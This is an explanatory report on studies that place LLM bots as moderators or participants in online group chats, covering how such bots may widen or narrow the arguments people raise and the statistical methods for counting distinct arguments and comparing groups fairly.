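# Language models as moderators or participants in online group discussion: effects on the range of arguments people raise

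## Arguments in group discussion, and the roles an AI can take

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read a conversation and reply to it. Researchers have begun adding LLMs to online group discussions, as moderators or participants, and measuring how this affects the range of arguments the human members raise. They start from an old finding in social psychology that people discussing a question usually voice only some of the relevant reasons, and often fewer than they collectively know.

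In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) gave groups of four or five people in the UK ten minutes to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. In one chat from December 2024, a member posting as Baldwin suggested using AI to analyse charts of vital signs, Lujan suggested imaging and medication doses, and Comer doubted that a chatbot could show much empathy. A bot named "Alex (Moderator)" then asked whether they had considered rare symptoms, which AI can spot in health data and humans might miss. Baldwin agreed at once, adding that an AI would have much larger databases and could replace a nurse in detecting problems. When Comer asked about mass unemployment among nurses, Baldwin replied that nurses are always needed.

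The point about rare symptoms is a bot-supplied argument, meaning that the AI raised it before any person did. This is separate from what Baldwin and Comer wrote afterwards and from how they felt about the interruption, which only a survey could measure. Research on these bots goes wrong most easily when it uses one of these as a measure of another. In a second group, the same bot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing healthcare systems, and the next two members to write kept writing about how inefficient healthcare is.

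A distinct argument is a reason for or against a position, counted once however often people repeat it. The individual count is the number of distinct arguments one person mentions, and the group count is the number mentioned by at least one human member of the group. If three members all bring up job losses, each person's individual count rises by one, and the group count also rises by one. Alex's messages don't add to either count, but an argument Alex raises counts toward both once a person mentions it. To find out which arguments a group has missed, the bot compares the chat with an argument list, a set of arguments on the topic drawn up in advance. Vuk and colleagues built theirs from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society.

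### Why arguments go unsaid

Some arguments never reach a discussion because people differ in interest, skill and spare time, and tend to talk where others already agree with them. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, analysed more than 100 million pieces of content on subjects such as gun control and abortion from Gab, Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, and found that clusters of like-minded users dominated the interaction. But on Reddit's main political forum during the 2016 US election, supporters of Trump and Clinton replied to the other camp more than to their own, according to *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit*. Even in a mixed forum, a few people can do most of the talking. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field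 Experiment*, start from the observation that a small group of active users often dominates while most people stay silent.

Some of that silence comes from feeling outnumbered. *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) describes Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence. According to the theory, people fear isolation, so they watch the media and those around them to judge which opinions are popular. Those who think they are in the minority go quiet. This makes the minority look smaller than it is, so more of its members go quiet, and the cycle repeats. Critics have doubted that everyone fears isolation equally and that people can sense how opinion is distributed across a whole society.

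The measured effect is modest. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) and found a correlation of .10 between how much support people perceive for their view and how readily they express it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in who speaks up. The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it reached .34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives. The effect is probably not at its strongest in a ten-minute chat among strangers.

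People also repeat what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain this by sampling from memory rather than by fear. Each member recalls only some of what they know, and an item comes up if at least one member recalls and mentions it. Suppose that in a group of four, each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, for a fact that all four know. Members also more readily recall information that supports the option they already prefer, and they feel they ought to argue for that option.

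### How a lopsided pool moves a group

The arguments that go unsaid tend to lie on one side, which may do more harm than losing a random selection would. Persuasive arguments theory links this imbalance to group polarisation, people's tendency to leave a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, argue that the exchange of arguments is enough to explain this polarisation.

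Stasser and Titus give an example in the spirit of that theory. Three people must choose between A and B, and there are seven equally convincing arguments for A and four for B. Each person knows all four arguments for B, the same four arguments for A, and one further argument for A that the other two have not thought of. So everyone starts with five arguments for A and four for B, and leans mildly towards A. If they tell each other everything, everyone finishes with seven for A and four for B. The lean grows because every argument that was new to somebody favoured A, not because anyone reasoned badly or gave in to pressure.

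The same arithmetic can also give the opposite result. Suppose the three share only one argument for A and each holds two more alone, while all of them still know the four for B. Each then starts with three arguments for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the group as a whole has seven for A. This is the structure of a hidden profile task, a group decision in which members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that each holds alone. Full exchange would reverse the preference, but groups seldom achieve it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 18% of groups with divided information chose the best candidate, against 83% of groups whose members had all read everything.

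Social comparison is a long-standing alternative to Burnstein and Vinokur's account. According to this theory, people want to stand well with the group and with themselves, so they adjust their position once they learn where the others are. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reviews the evidence and finds strong support for both explanations. Learning other people's positions without any discussion produces a shift about half as large as discussion does. This is hard to explain if only arguments change people's positions, though Sunstein points out that another person's view may itself count as information.

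A cleaner test uses groups that begin evenly divided. Social comparison implies that the two camps should move further apart, because each member has allies to keep up with. Persuasive arguments theory implies that they should converge, because each camp hears reasons it lacked. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports massive convergence and comparatively little ordinary polarisation. Sunstein notes that such groups converge most on obscure matters of fact and least on familiar public questions such as capital punishment. Persuasive arguments theory can explain this, because most people have already heard both sides of a question that has been argued about for decades. An AI that brings in missing arguments should therefore contribute more on a fresh topic than on a familiar one.

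Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness each influenced how far groups shifted. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, showed in two studies that part of the polarisation comes from people stating their attitudes repeatedly. A count of distinct arguments excludes repetition, so two groups with the same count could end up with quite different attitudes.

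### What a wide pool is for

Political philosophers had their own reasons for wanting groups to consider many arguments. John Rawls, whom Sunstein quotes, valued discussion for "enlarging the range of arguments", because no single legislator knows everything the others know. Jürgen Habermas went further with his "ideal speech situation", a thought experiment in which, as *Deliberative Distortions?* summarises it, participants raise every possible argument, answer each one, and weigh them all free of coercion. Counting the arguments a group raises measures only the first of these steps, so a chat in which five people each give three reasons and answer none would score well despite being a poor deliberation.

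Breadth is also only one of many qualities that researchers look for in a discussion. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, group these qualities under seventeen headings, including coherence, turn-taking, politeness and empathy. Diversity of perspectives shares a heading with informativeness. These qualities can conflict. An argument from outside the group may interrupt a productive line of thought, and Vuk and colleagues suggest that participants may see such contributions as intrusions. Additions also differ in value. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that members of three-person groups talked mostly about facts they all had, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

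A harder problem is that nobody can say which range of views is appropriate without already having some opinion on the question under discussion. Sunstein raises this problem about the make-up of groups, but it applies equally to lists of arguments, because whoever compiles the list decides what counts as missing.

### The job and the label

Alex only supplies content. Two, five and eight minutes into the chat, an LLM compares the conversation with the argument list, picks one of the missing arguments at random, and posts it after the words "Have you considered". Alex does not ask anyone to respond.

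Other bots manage the process. They summarise key points, invite quiet members to write, or remind people of the rules, and they may never state an argument. If a group raises more arguments with a bot that states none, the extra arguments came from its members. Managing the process is therefore a natural remedy for silence and for facts that only one person holds, but it cannot supply arguments that no one present has thought of, and a like-minded group may lack many. An AI can also dissent, arguing against whatever the group seems to be settling on. The relevant precedent is Solomon Asch's work on conformity, in which people matched the lengths of lines. They ordinarily made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but they erred 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group, who were in on the experiment, backed a wrong answer. A single dissenter in the group cut conformity sharply. An AI may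 also chat as a peer, offering opinions and responding to other people's as any member might, without being assigned to widen the range of arguments.

Actual systems mix these roles. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared two agents in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised what people said and looked for common ground. The other used personas, which are profiles given to a model so that it speaks as a certain kind of person. The researchers built these from a survey of over 12,000 people. The agent looked for a persona whose view was missing from the chat and argued from that position, so it both supplied content and dissented. The field's terms do little to distinguish such roles. Korre and colleagues observe that computer scientists mostly use "moderation" for flagging or removing unwanted posts, while social scientists use "facilitation" for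 a broader, more active role. They also observe that there is no agreed taxonomy of facilitators' interventions. Two experiments on "AI moderators" may therefore have tested quite unrelated behaviour.

How an AI is presented to people is separate from what it does. In this report, a moderator is an agent presented as guiding the discussion, which some studies call a "facilitator". An AI participant is an AI agent that posts as one member among others, whether or not it is labelled as one. Disclosure means telling people that an agent in their discussion is an AI. Vuk and colleagues kept the bot's job the same and changed only its presentation. The bot appeared as "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)", with the moderators' messages highlighted in orange. Any difference between those conditions can only come from how the bot was presented. When a study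 compares a summarising "moderator" with an opinionated "participant", both the job and the label change, so their effects can't be separated.

### Widening or narrowing

One expectation is that an AI widens the range of arguments people raise. Vuk and colleagues preregistered this as their main hypothesis, publicly committing to it and to their analysis before they collected the data. A bot can supply a missing argument even when every member leans the same way. People may then adopt that argument or, like Comer with the unemployed nurses, raise an objection the bot never mentioned. Someone who privately held the missing view may also find it easier to speak once the bot has posted it.

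An AI could instead narrow discussion, in two ways. First, if a model tends to write much the same thing wherever it is asked, adding it to many discussions adds the same few ideas to all of them. Researchers often look for this with semantic similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning, computed from numerical representations of the texts. They interpret a lower average similarity as a wider range of ideas. Second, people have little time and attention to spare in a ten-minute chat, and Vuk and colleagues themselves suggest that a conspicuous bot may draw people towards its arguments and away from producing their own. Xia and colleagues also worry that agents that seek consensus may pull members towards the view the group already favours, though their trial had only sixteen students and they call its findings descriptive.

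Crowding out is easy to miss in a transcript. Suppose a group would have voiced fifteen arguments on its own. A bot raises three others, and the members take up two of them but, while discussing those, never get round to three of their own. The transcript still contains fifteen distinct arguments, counting the bot's, but the members voiced only fourteen of them.

Both expectations can come true, because one concerns the range of arguments within a group and the other concerns how similar groups are to one another. A bot that draws on one list of arguments may increase the number of arguments raised in every group it joins, while making discussions across groups more alike than they would have been without it.

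## How distinct arguments are counted

To count the distinct arguments in a chat, researchers have to decide when two comments make the same argument. Suppose one member writes that AI would find cancers sooner, and another writes that patients would wait less for their results. These count as one argument or two, depending on how finely the researcher divides the subject. Some researchers start with a list of arguments and match comments to it. Others sort the comments into groups afterwards. Researchers can also skip the counting and either score how similar the comments are or ask participants how varied the discussion seemed.

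### Matching comments to a list

Vuk and colleagues drew up a list of 38 arguments, each with a short name, such as "job loss" or "data privacy", and an explanation. After the discussions, they removed the bot's messages and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the list and one human comment at a time. They instructed the model to return the arguments on the list that the comment explicitly mentioned, or a set phrase if it found no argument. The count for each individual or group is the number of different arguments the model returned.

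This method measures every group against the same categories, so scores are comparable across chats, but it misses any argument that isn't on the list. In one of the published chats, a member called Bravo wrote that AI "is going to be used regardless so we should work with it", a reason for accepting AI in healthcare that none of the 38 entries covers. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that their list consists of expert or mainstream ideas and leaves out fringe opinions.

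Such gaps don't affect all groups equally, because the bot takes its suggestions from the same list used to count arguments. Its suggestions can therefore always be counted, unlike some of the arguments people think of themselves. If a suggestion about data privacy draws a group away from Bravo's point, the count rises by one even though the group has only exchanged one argument for another.

A model that reads comments one at a time can also miss arguments that depend on earlier messages. In the full chat, Baldwin's reply about larger databases, which began with "exactly", was clearly agreeing with the bot about rare symptoms. A model that sees only the reply may credit Baldwin with only the entry on processing large amounts of data.

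### Making an argument and rejecting it

In the chat with Bravo, a member called Terry warned that AI would cut a lot of jobs. Morales later replied that new kinds of work might appear, so "it's not just losses". Morales mentioned job losses to play them down, but GPT-4o was asked only which arguments a comment mentioned, so it could have counted the reply as an argument that AI destroys jobs. The prompt had no entry for Morales's actual argument, that AI may create jobs.

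This mistake would not have changed the group count, because Terry had already raised job losses. But if the bot supplied an argument and the only member who mentioned it did so to dismiss it, the group would be counted as having raised an argument that none of its members had put forward.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, use a scheme that separates the two cases. They designed it for essays that LLMs write on contested questions, but it would work on chat comments too. Their judge, meaning a model that labels text according to instructions, is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It receives the question, the essay and one key point, which is a short statement of a single consideration. It then quotes any sentences that express the key point and gives one of three verdicts:

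- YES, if the essay expresses the key point as a claim of its own, however briefly.
- DISMISSED, if the essay mentions the key point only to counter it or set it aside.
- NO, if the essay doesn't express it.

The instructions include examples of difficult cases. One essay says that some people think uniforms limit self-expression, but that pupils can express themselves through art and sport. The key point "School uniform is harming the student's self expression" is therefore marked DISMISSED. An opening such as "some argue" is not enough for that verdict, because the essay must also counter the point. A shared subject is not enough for a YES. An essay complaining that nobody can inspect homeschools gets a NO for the key point that parents are not qualified to teach, although both concern the quality of homeschooling.

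Two people independently labelled 200 pairs of essays and key points. The judge agreed with one of them on 93.5% of the pairs and with the other on 93.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 90.5%. Agreement was lowest on the pairs the judge labelled DISMISSED, where the two people agreed with the judge 80% and 82% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. So people also find it hard to tell whether a writer has rejected a point or only qualified it, and a better model would not remove that difficulty.

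Whether a rejected argument should count depends on the research question. Vuk and colleagues wanted to know which arguments people engage with, by introducing them or responding to them, and a rejection is a response. If the question is which reasons people offer for their positions, a rejected argument should not count. Researchers who label rejected arguments separately can report the count with and without them.

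### How fine the list is

Some of the 38 entries are hard to tell apart. "Diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis" both refer to AI diagnosing illness faster. "Diagnosis interpretability" and "AI transparency" both concern systems whose workings people can't follow. Three others cover the privacy of patient data, its misuse, and pressure on patients to share it. Merging each of these sets would shorten the list to 34. A group that mentioned all seven entries would score seven on the original list but three on the merged one.

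A finer list raises the count for every group. This need not distort a comparison between groups, but it does if one group's extra arguments come mainly from the finely divided parts of the list. Suppose a group has discussed quicker diagnosis and the model has matched this to "diagnosis speed". The bot may then treat "timeliness of diagnosis" as missing and suggest it. If a member explicitly agrees, the count rises by one, although the group had already made the point. A researcher can check whether this affects a result by merging the near-duplicates and counting again.

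### Grouping comments without a list

Researchers can count distinct arguments without listing them in advance by judging whether the two arguments in each pair are the same. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this with essays that people and LLMs had written for the same public debates. One of Google's Gemini models extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The researchers treated pairs with either of the first two labels as substantially the same argument.

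Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs by hand. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 for the four labels and 0.80 for the simpler choice between substantially the same and not. The model agreed with each researcher on 93% of the simpler choices, but on the exact labels it agreed with one on only 69% and the other on 63%. Finer distinctions between arguments therefore give more detail but are much less reliable.

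This method would detect Bravo's argument, but labelling pairs does not by itself produce a count. "AI speeds up diagnosis" may overlap with "AI saves staff time", which may overlap with "AI cuts costs", while the first and third have little in common. These three count as one argument if a chain of overlaps is enough to group them, and as two if every member of a group has to overlap with every other.

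The groups also depend on which comments are sorted together. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, drew random sets of 30 to 50 arguments on whether governments should regulate social media. Both of the sets they show contained arguments about free expression and harmful content, but one led to key points about influence on society and the accountability of platforms, and the other to key points about preventing crime and protecting users' data. A researcher who sorted each chat separately would therefore compare counts based on different categories. It is safer to sort the comments from all the chats together, without showing the sorter which chats had a bot.

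### What was wrong with a standard benchmark

Shi and Cocarascu also checked ArgKP21, a dataset of arguments, key points and matches between them that researchers use as the reference answer to test automatic grouping. Its creators wrote the key points as general statements about each topic, rather than drawing them from the arguments, and then matched arguments to them one pair at a time. New annotators reviewed the three topics in its test portion.

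For each key point, the annotators first picked out the arguments filed under it that expressed its reasoning. They kept 68.3% of the arguments overall, and between 59.1% and 83.2% depending on the topic. They then chose the smallest set of key points that still contained every distinct idea, which kept 52.5% of the key points. For one topic, they also examined the arguments that the benchmark had marked as matching no key point. They confirmed this for only 33.6% and matched the rest to key points already on the list.

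For comparison, the annotators judged the key points and argument groups produced by Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model that the researchers had not tuned for the task. They kept 95.2% of its key points and 85.7% of the arguments in its groups.

Each fault would affect a count of distinct arguments differently. When an argument is matched to the wrong key point, the count includes a reason the person never gave. When two key points duplicate each other, one idea can count as two. Arguments wrongly marked as unmatched are left out. These errors may partly cancel out, but nothing ensures that they do. The benchmark is also a poor guide for choosing a counting method, because a method that reproduces its mistakes will score higher than one that groups the arguments correctly.

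The figure for duplicates is less certain than the other two, because a single annotator judged each topic and one of the mergers is debatable. The benchmark lists five key points for making childhood vaccination compulsory: vaccines are effective, they save lives, they protect others, they stop disease spreading, and children should not suffer from preventable diseases. The annotator merged these into two, saving lives and preventing suffering. Someone studying the ethics of compulsion would count protecting others separately from effectiveness, because protecting others is a reason to compel people to vaccinate, while effectiveness could equally support leaving the choice to parents. The 52.5% therefore partly reflects a choice about how finely to divide arguments, not just faults in the data.

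Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took their key points from an earlier release of the same benchmark, which covers 28 other topics. That release was built with the same procedure, and some of its key points look just as close in meaning. On school uniforms, for instance, one key point is about harm to self-expression and another is about harm to individuality. The new annotators did not check the earlier release, so their percentages can't be applied to those topics.

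### Individual and group counts

The average individual count and the group count can rank two groups in opposite order. Suppose five people each give three arguments, and no two people give the same one. The average individual count is 3 and the group count is 15. In a second group, five people all give the same three arguments and each adds one that nobody else mentions. The average individual count is 4, but the group count is only 3 + 5 = 8.

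A bot could increase the number of arguments each member mentions while reducing the number of distinct arguments in the discussion. Suppose five members would each have given three arguments that no one else gave. The bot posts three other arguments, and every member repeats all three but, being short of time, gives only one of their own. Each member now mentions four arguments instead of three, but the discussion contains eight distinct arguments instead of fifteen.

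Vuk and colleagues made the individual count their main preregistered outcome and also reported group counts to show how large the effects were. The individual count better measures how many considerations each person is dealing with, but the group count is the relevant measure of the range of arguments a group has in front of it.

### Correcting for the amount of talk

People who talk more mention more arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found the same pattern in LLMs, as all eight models they tested covered more key points when allowed more words. A bot that gets people to write more will therefore tend to raise the number of distinct arguments, even if it suggests no new ones.

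Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in two samples of different sizes. They deal with it by rarefaction, which gives the number of species one would expect in a smaller random sample. For arguments, let N be the total number of mentions in a chat, and let Nᵢ be the number of mentions of argument i. The expected number of distinct arguments in a random sample of n mentions is

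E(Sₙ) = Σᵢ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the probability that the sample misses argument i altogether. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that argument i turns up at least once, and adding these probabilities over all the arguments gives the expected count.

If a chat has six mentions of arguments, three of job losses, two of privacy and one of cost, there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to draw three mentions. One draw misses job losses, four miss privacy and ten miss cost, so the arguments appear with probabilities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. The expected number of distinct arguments in the sample is the sum of these probabilities, 2.25. If a second chat has only three mentions, each of a different argument, a sample of three contains all 3. Both chats contain three distinct arguments, but the second is more varied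 for the amount people said.

Kim and colleagues use a related formula that gives a share rather than a number. It is the share of arguments in a random sample that have no match within that sample. If a set G contains |G| arguments, and argument i matches dᵢ of the others, the unique rate in a sample of size m is

Uₘ(G) = (1/|G|) Σᵢ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

In the chat with six mentions, only the one about cost has no match, so the unique rate is 1/6, or about 17%. For samples of three it averages about 52%, because a small sample often contains just one of the mentions of job losses or privacy. Unless the researcher fixes the sample size, a large set will therefore look more repetitive than it is when compared with a small one. The unique rate also measures something different from rarefaction, because an argument that two people make lowers the unique rate but still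 counts as one distinct argument in rarefaction.

Both formulas assume that mentions are drawn at random. In a conversation, mentions cluster because people reply to one another about the same thing, so the formulas describe the finished chat better than they predict what a shorter one would have contained. The correction can also hide a real benefit if a bot widens the discussion by getting quiet members to write, because it adjusts for the extra talk. Studies should report both the uncorrected count, which shows whether people raised more arguments, and the corrected count, which shows whether they raised more for the amount they said.

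### What labelling errors do to a count

If a group writes 60 comments and in 5% of them the judge finds an argument that isn't there, the result is three false mentions. In trials of discussion bots, groups with and without a bot differ by roughly one or two distinct arguments, so even a low error rate can produce an error as large as the effect.

Some false mentions don't change the group count because they fall on arguments the group did make. If a group has made 15 of the 38 arguments on a list and false mentions fall evenly across it, each has a 23 in 38 chance of landing on a new one. Three false mentions then add about 1.8 to the group count on average. The assumed error rate of 5% is not pessimistic. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's two annotators checked 60 YES verdicts, and one disagreed with about one verdict and the other with four, or between 2% and 7%. Those verdicts were on tidy essays,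 and the error rate may be higher for chat messages, which are full of fragments and typing errors.

Group counts are much more sensitive to false mentions than to missed ones. If the judge overlooks a mention of job losses, the writer's individual count falls by one, but the group count falls only if the judge overlooks every mention of job losses in the chat. With three mentions, and a 20% chance of missing each one independently, that happens 0.8% of the time. If the judge records an argument that nobody made, however, that single error is enough to raise the group count.

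A single agreement figure does not separate false mentions from omissions. Vuk and colleagues' two coders agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of the cases in a sample of 100 comments, but the disagreements could have been mostly one or the other.

Errors that are equally common in every group largely cancel out in a comparison. Errors that the bot makes more likely are a bigger problem because they can be mistaken for an effect of the bot on the discussion. For example, after a bot asks about data privacy, members tend to use its words, if only to say that privacy isn't their main worry. A judge that matches on vocabulary will then count more arguments in these chats than in chats without a bot. To rule this out, human coders who don't know which chats had a bot should check comments from both kinds of chat, and record separately the arguments the judge wrongly counted and those it missed.

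In their survey of ways to evaluate online discussion, Korre and colleagues report that LLMs are worse at assessing whole discussions than at smaller tasks, especially when measuring diversity. This is a reason to have a model label single comments, with enough of the preceding chat to make sense of them, and have an ordinary program do the counting.

### Average semantic similarity

Some researchers don't identify arguments at all. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, used a language model called SBERT to turn each post into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two posts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the posts have nothing to do with each other. For n posts with vectors e₁ to eₙ, the average over all pairs is

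mean similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ<ⱼ (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

The sum includes each pair of posts once, and n posts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues used the first 15 posts in each thread, which makes 105 pairs.

The method takes little effort, needs no list and gives the same result every time. Chakraborty and colleagues analyzed only the first 15 posts, which kept long threads from differing from short ones just because of their length but left out everything people wrote later. In a busy chat, a bot might make only one suggestion in the first 15 posts.

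Two texts can get a high similarity score without making the same argument. "AI will put nurses out of work" and "AI will not put nurses out of work" are likely to score as very similar, although they support opposite sides. A story about a relative's wrong diagnosis and a general remark about error rates may score as quite different, even if both people are arguing that AI makes mistakes.

A low average similarity can also result from people wandering off the subject rather than raising a wide range of ideas about it. For example, three posts on AI in healthcare might each have a similarity of 0.5 with the others, giving an average of 0.5. If someone then adds a new argument about healthcare, with a similarity of 0.4 to each of the three, the average over the six pairs falls to 0.45. If that person instead writes about last night's football, with a similarity of 0.1 to each, the average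 falls to 0.30. That drop is four times as large, even though the football post adds no argument about healthcare.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to separate a wider range of ideas on a topic from drift away from it. They asked students to discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions. In threads with AI agents, the students' posts were less similar to one another and contained more about games, films and other holidays. A film that a family watches every Thanksgiving is a tradition and belongs in the discussion, while a post about another holiday may be off topic. Both kinds of post lower the average similarity. The students also had no position to argue for, so the result concerns the range of topics and experiences rather than arguments.

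Comparing the topics of comments with those of the thread they join can reveal drift. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in simulated threads, comparing AI-written comments with human comments from the same thread and from other threads in the same field. Their distance measure is 0 when two sets of comments cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 when they share no topics. The average distance was 0.044 to the same thread and 0.226 to other threads, so the AI comments had stayed on topic. The same comparison for human posts would help show whether a fall in similarity came from new ideas on the question or from a change of subject.

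### Participants' own ratings

The remaining approach is to ask participants. After the chat, Vuk and colleagues had them rate, from 1 to 5, how diverse the viewpoints were and how often they came across arguments they had not considered. Such ratings need no list or judge, and they are the only measure here that can show whether an argument was new to the person reading it.

That also makes them a weak measure of range. Someone who has never thought about the subject may report more new arguments after hearing three than a well-informed participant does after hearing fifteen. The question about new arguments also does not separate the other members' arguments from the bot's. Vuk and colleagues treat the answers partly as a check that people had noticed the bot's suggestions.

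People in chats with the bot reported seeing new arguments more often, but they did not rate the viewpoints as more diverse. The ratings also did not always match the counts. In the second experiment, when the bot appeared simply as "Alex", people reported more new arguments than those in chats without a bot, but their individual counts were no higher. They had evidently read new arguments without using them in what they wrote.

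## What a fair comparison between groups requires

To measure a bot's effect on a discussion, researchers need to know how many arguments the same people would have raised without it. Nobody can run the same discussion twice, so experimenters randomly choose which groups get the bot and then compare averages. In Vuk and colleagues' trials, people waited in a waiting room for up to five minutes until there were enough to form a group, and the researchers then assigned the whole group to one condition. They couldn't assign members individually because everyone in a chat reads the same messages.

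Whole groups still need to be randomised when an LLM messages members privately, because a member who acts on a private suggestion changes what the others read. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose between job candidates, and in one condition an LLM wrote to each member separately. For this reason, they too randomised whole groups.

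### Five members are not five independent observations

If one member brings up job losses, others answer, and an argumentative member can draw three reasons out of someone who would have given one elsewhere. Individual counts from the same chat therefore tend to resemble one another, and a second member's count adds less information than a count from a different chat would. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between groups:

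ρ = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²)

Here s_b² is the variance between groups and s_w² is the variance among members of the same group. If ρ is 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1 they are identical. For groups of m people, the design effect is

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. With groups of five and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so 1,000 participants provide as much information as about 556 independent people. A researcher who ignores the grouping will use standard errors that are too small by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.34. If the bot has no effect, the researcher's test will then give a false positive about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

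*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. In Vuk and colleagues' two trials, ρ for the individual count was only about 0.01 and 0.03, so the correction there is small.

Large groups need more care because, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out, the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people in each. For k groups of m people, the effective sample is km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. This never exceeds k/ρ, however large m is. Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 students in nine threads, or about 25 per thread. If ρ were 0.2, those students would provide as much information as about 39 independent people, and adding thousands more to the same nine threads could not raise that above 45.

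When each group supplies a single count, the sample size is the number of groups, and the analysis needs no correction for group membership. Researchers can treat survey answers the same way by averaging them within each group, as *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) did in an experiment with 281 groups. Córdova and colleagues instead kept the individual ratings and adjusted the standard errors for group membership.

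Another option is to give every group every condition. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three divide money between charities in three rounds, each under a different condition and in random order. Comparing a group with itself removes differences between talkative and quiet groups, and according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) this can largely recover the statistical power lost to clustering. This design suits argument counts less well, because members who have read a bot's arguments in one round will remember them in the next, so each round needs a fresh topic. Even with a fresh topic, members may have picked up the habit of looking for what the group has missed.

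### When people repeat the bot

Suppose a group would, on its own, have raised 12 arguments about AI in healthcare. A bot asks whether the members have considered drug development, translation for patients, and the right not to know about future illness. One member replies that faster drug development would be great, another agrees that translation would help, and nobody takes up the third. The group's count rises from 12 to 14, though both added arguments came from the bot.

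Deleting the bot's messages before counting doesn't prevent this, because the repeated arguments are now in human comments. A researcher can instead split the group count into R, the bot-supplied arguments that people went on to mention, and O, all the other arguments they mentioned. Groups without a bot have only O, so on average

gain = R + (O with bot − O without bot)

In the example, the gain of 2 is 2 + (12 − 12). If someone had also answered that a mistranslated dose could kill a patient, the gain would be 2 + (13 − 12) = 3. That argument would be new to both the bot and the group, and the bot would have prompted it without supplying it.

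This simple split is slightly biased against the bot. Participants may raise an argument after seven minutes that no one had raised after two. That argument counts toward O in a group without a bot, but toward R in a group where the bot raised it first. The bot will therefore seem to have crowded out an argument that it only raised sooner than participants would have.

Researchers can correct for this by running the same software silently in the control groups. It picks missing arguments at the same moments but doesn't post them, and the researchers record how often people mention the withheld arguments later. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

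| Distinct arguments per group | Bot posts | Bot stays silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three arguments it picked | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All other arguments | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Group count | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

The whole gain here consists of suggestions from the bot that people took up. The simple split would have compared 12.0 with 12.5 and suggested that members raised half an argument fewer of their own.

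Repetition has some value, because someone who repeats a bot's argument has at least read it. They may also have already thought of it but kept quiet. To check, researchers could ask everyone to list their reasons privately before the chat. The bot helped someone speak if its argument was already on a member's list, and introduced the argument if it was on nobody's list. Writing a list may itself make people raise more arguments, so the control groups would have to do it too.

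### One list for prompting and scoring

The repetition problem gets worse when the same list is used for both prompting and scoring, as in Vuk and colleagues' trials, because a repeated suggestion always earns a point and a member's own idea may not. Education researchers have a similar problem when the developers of a teaching programme also write the test. Effects are larger on average on such tests than on independent ones.

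A simple remedy is for the software to give the bot a random 19 of the 38 arguments for each group and withhold the other 19. A gain on the withheld arguments can't come from people repeating the bot's messages, so it measures whether the bot stimulated further thought. Near-duplicates such as "diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis" would have to stay in the same half, because otherwise a member who agreed with the bot about one could be credited with raising the other.

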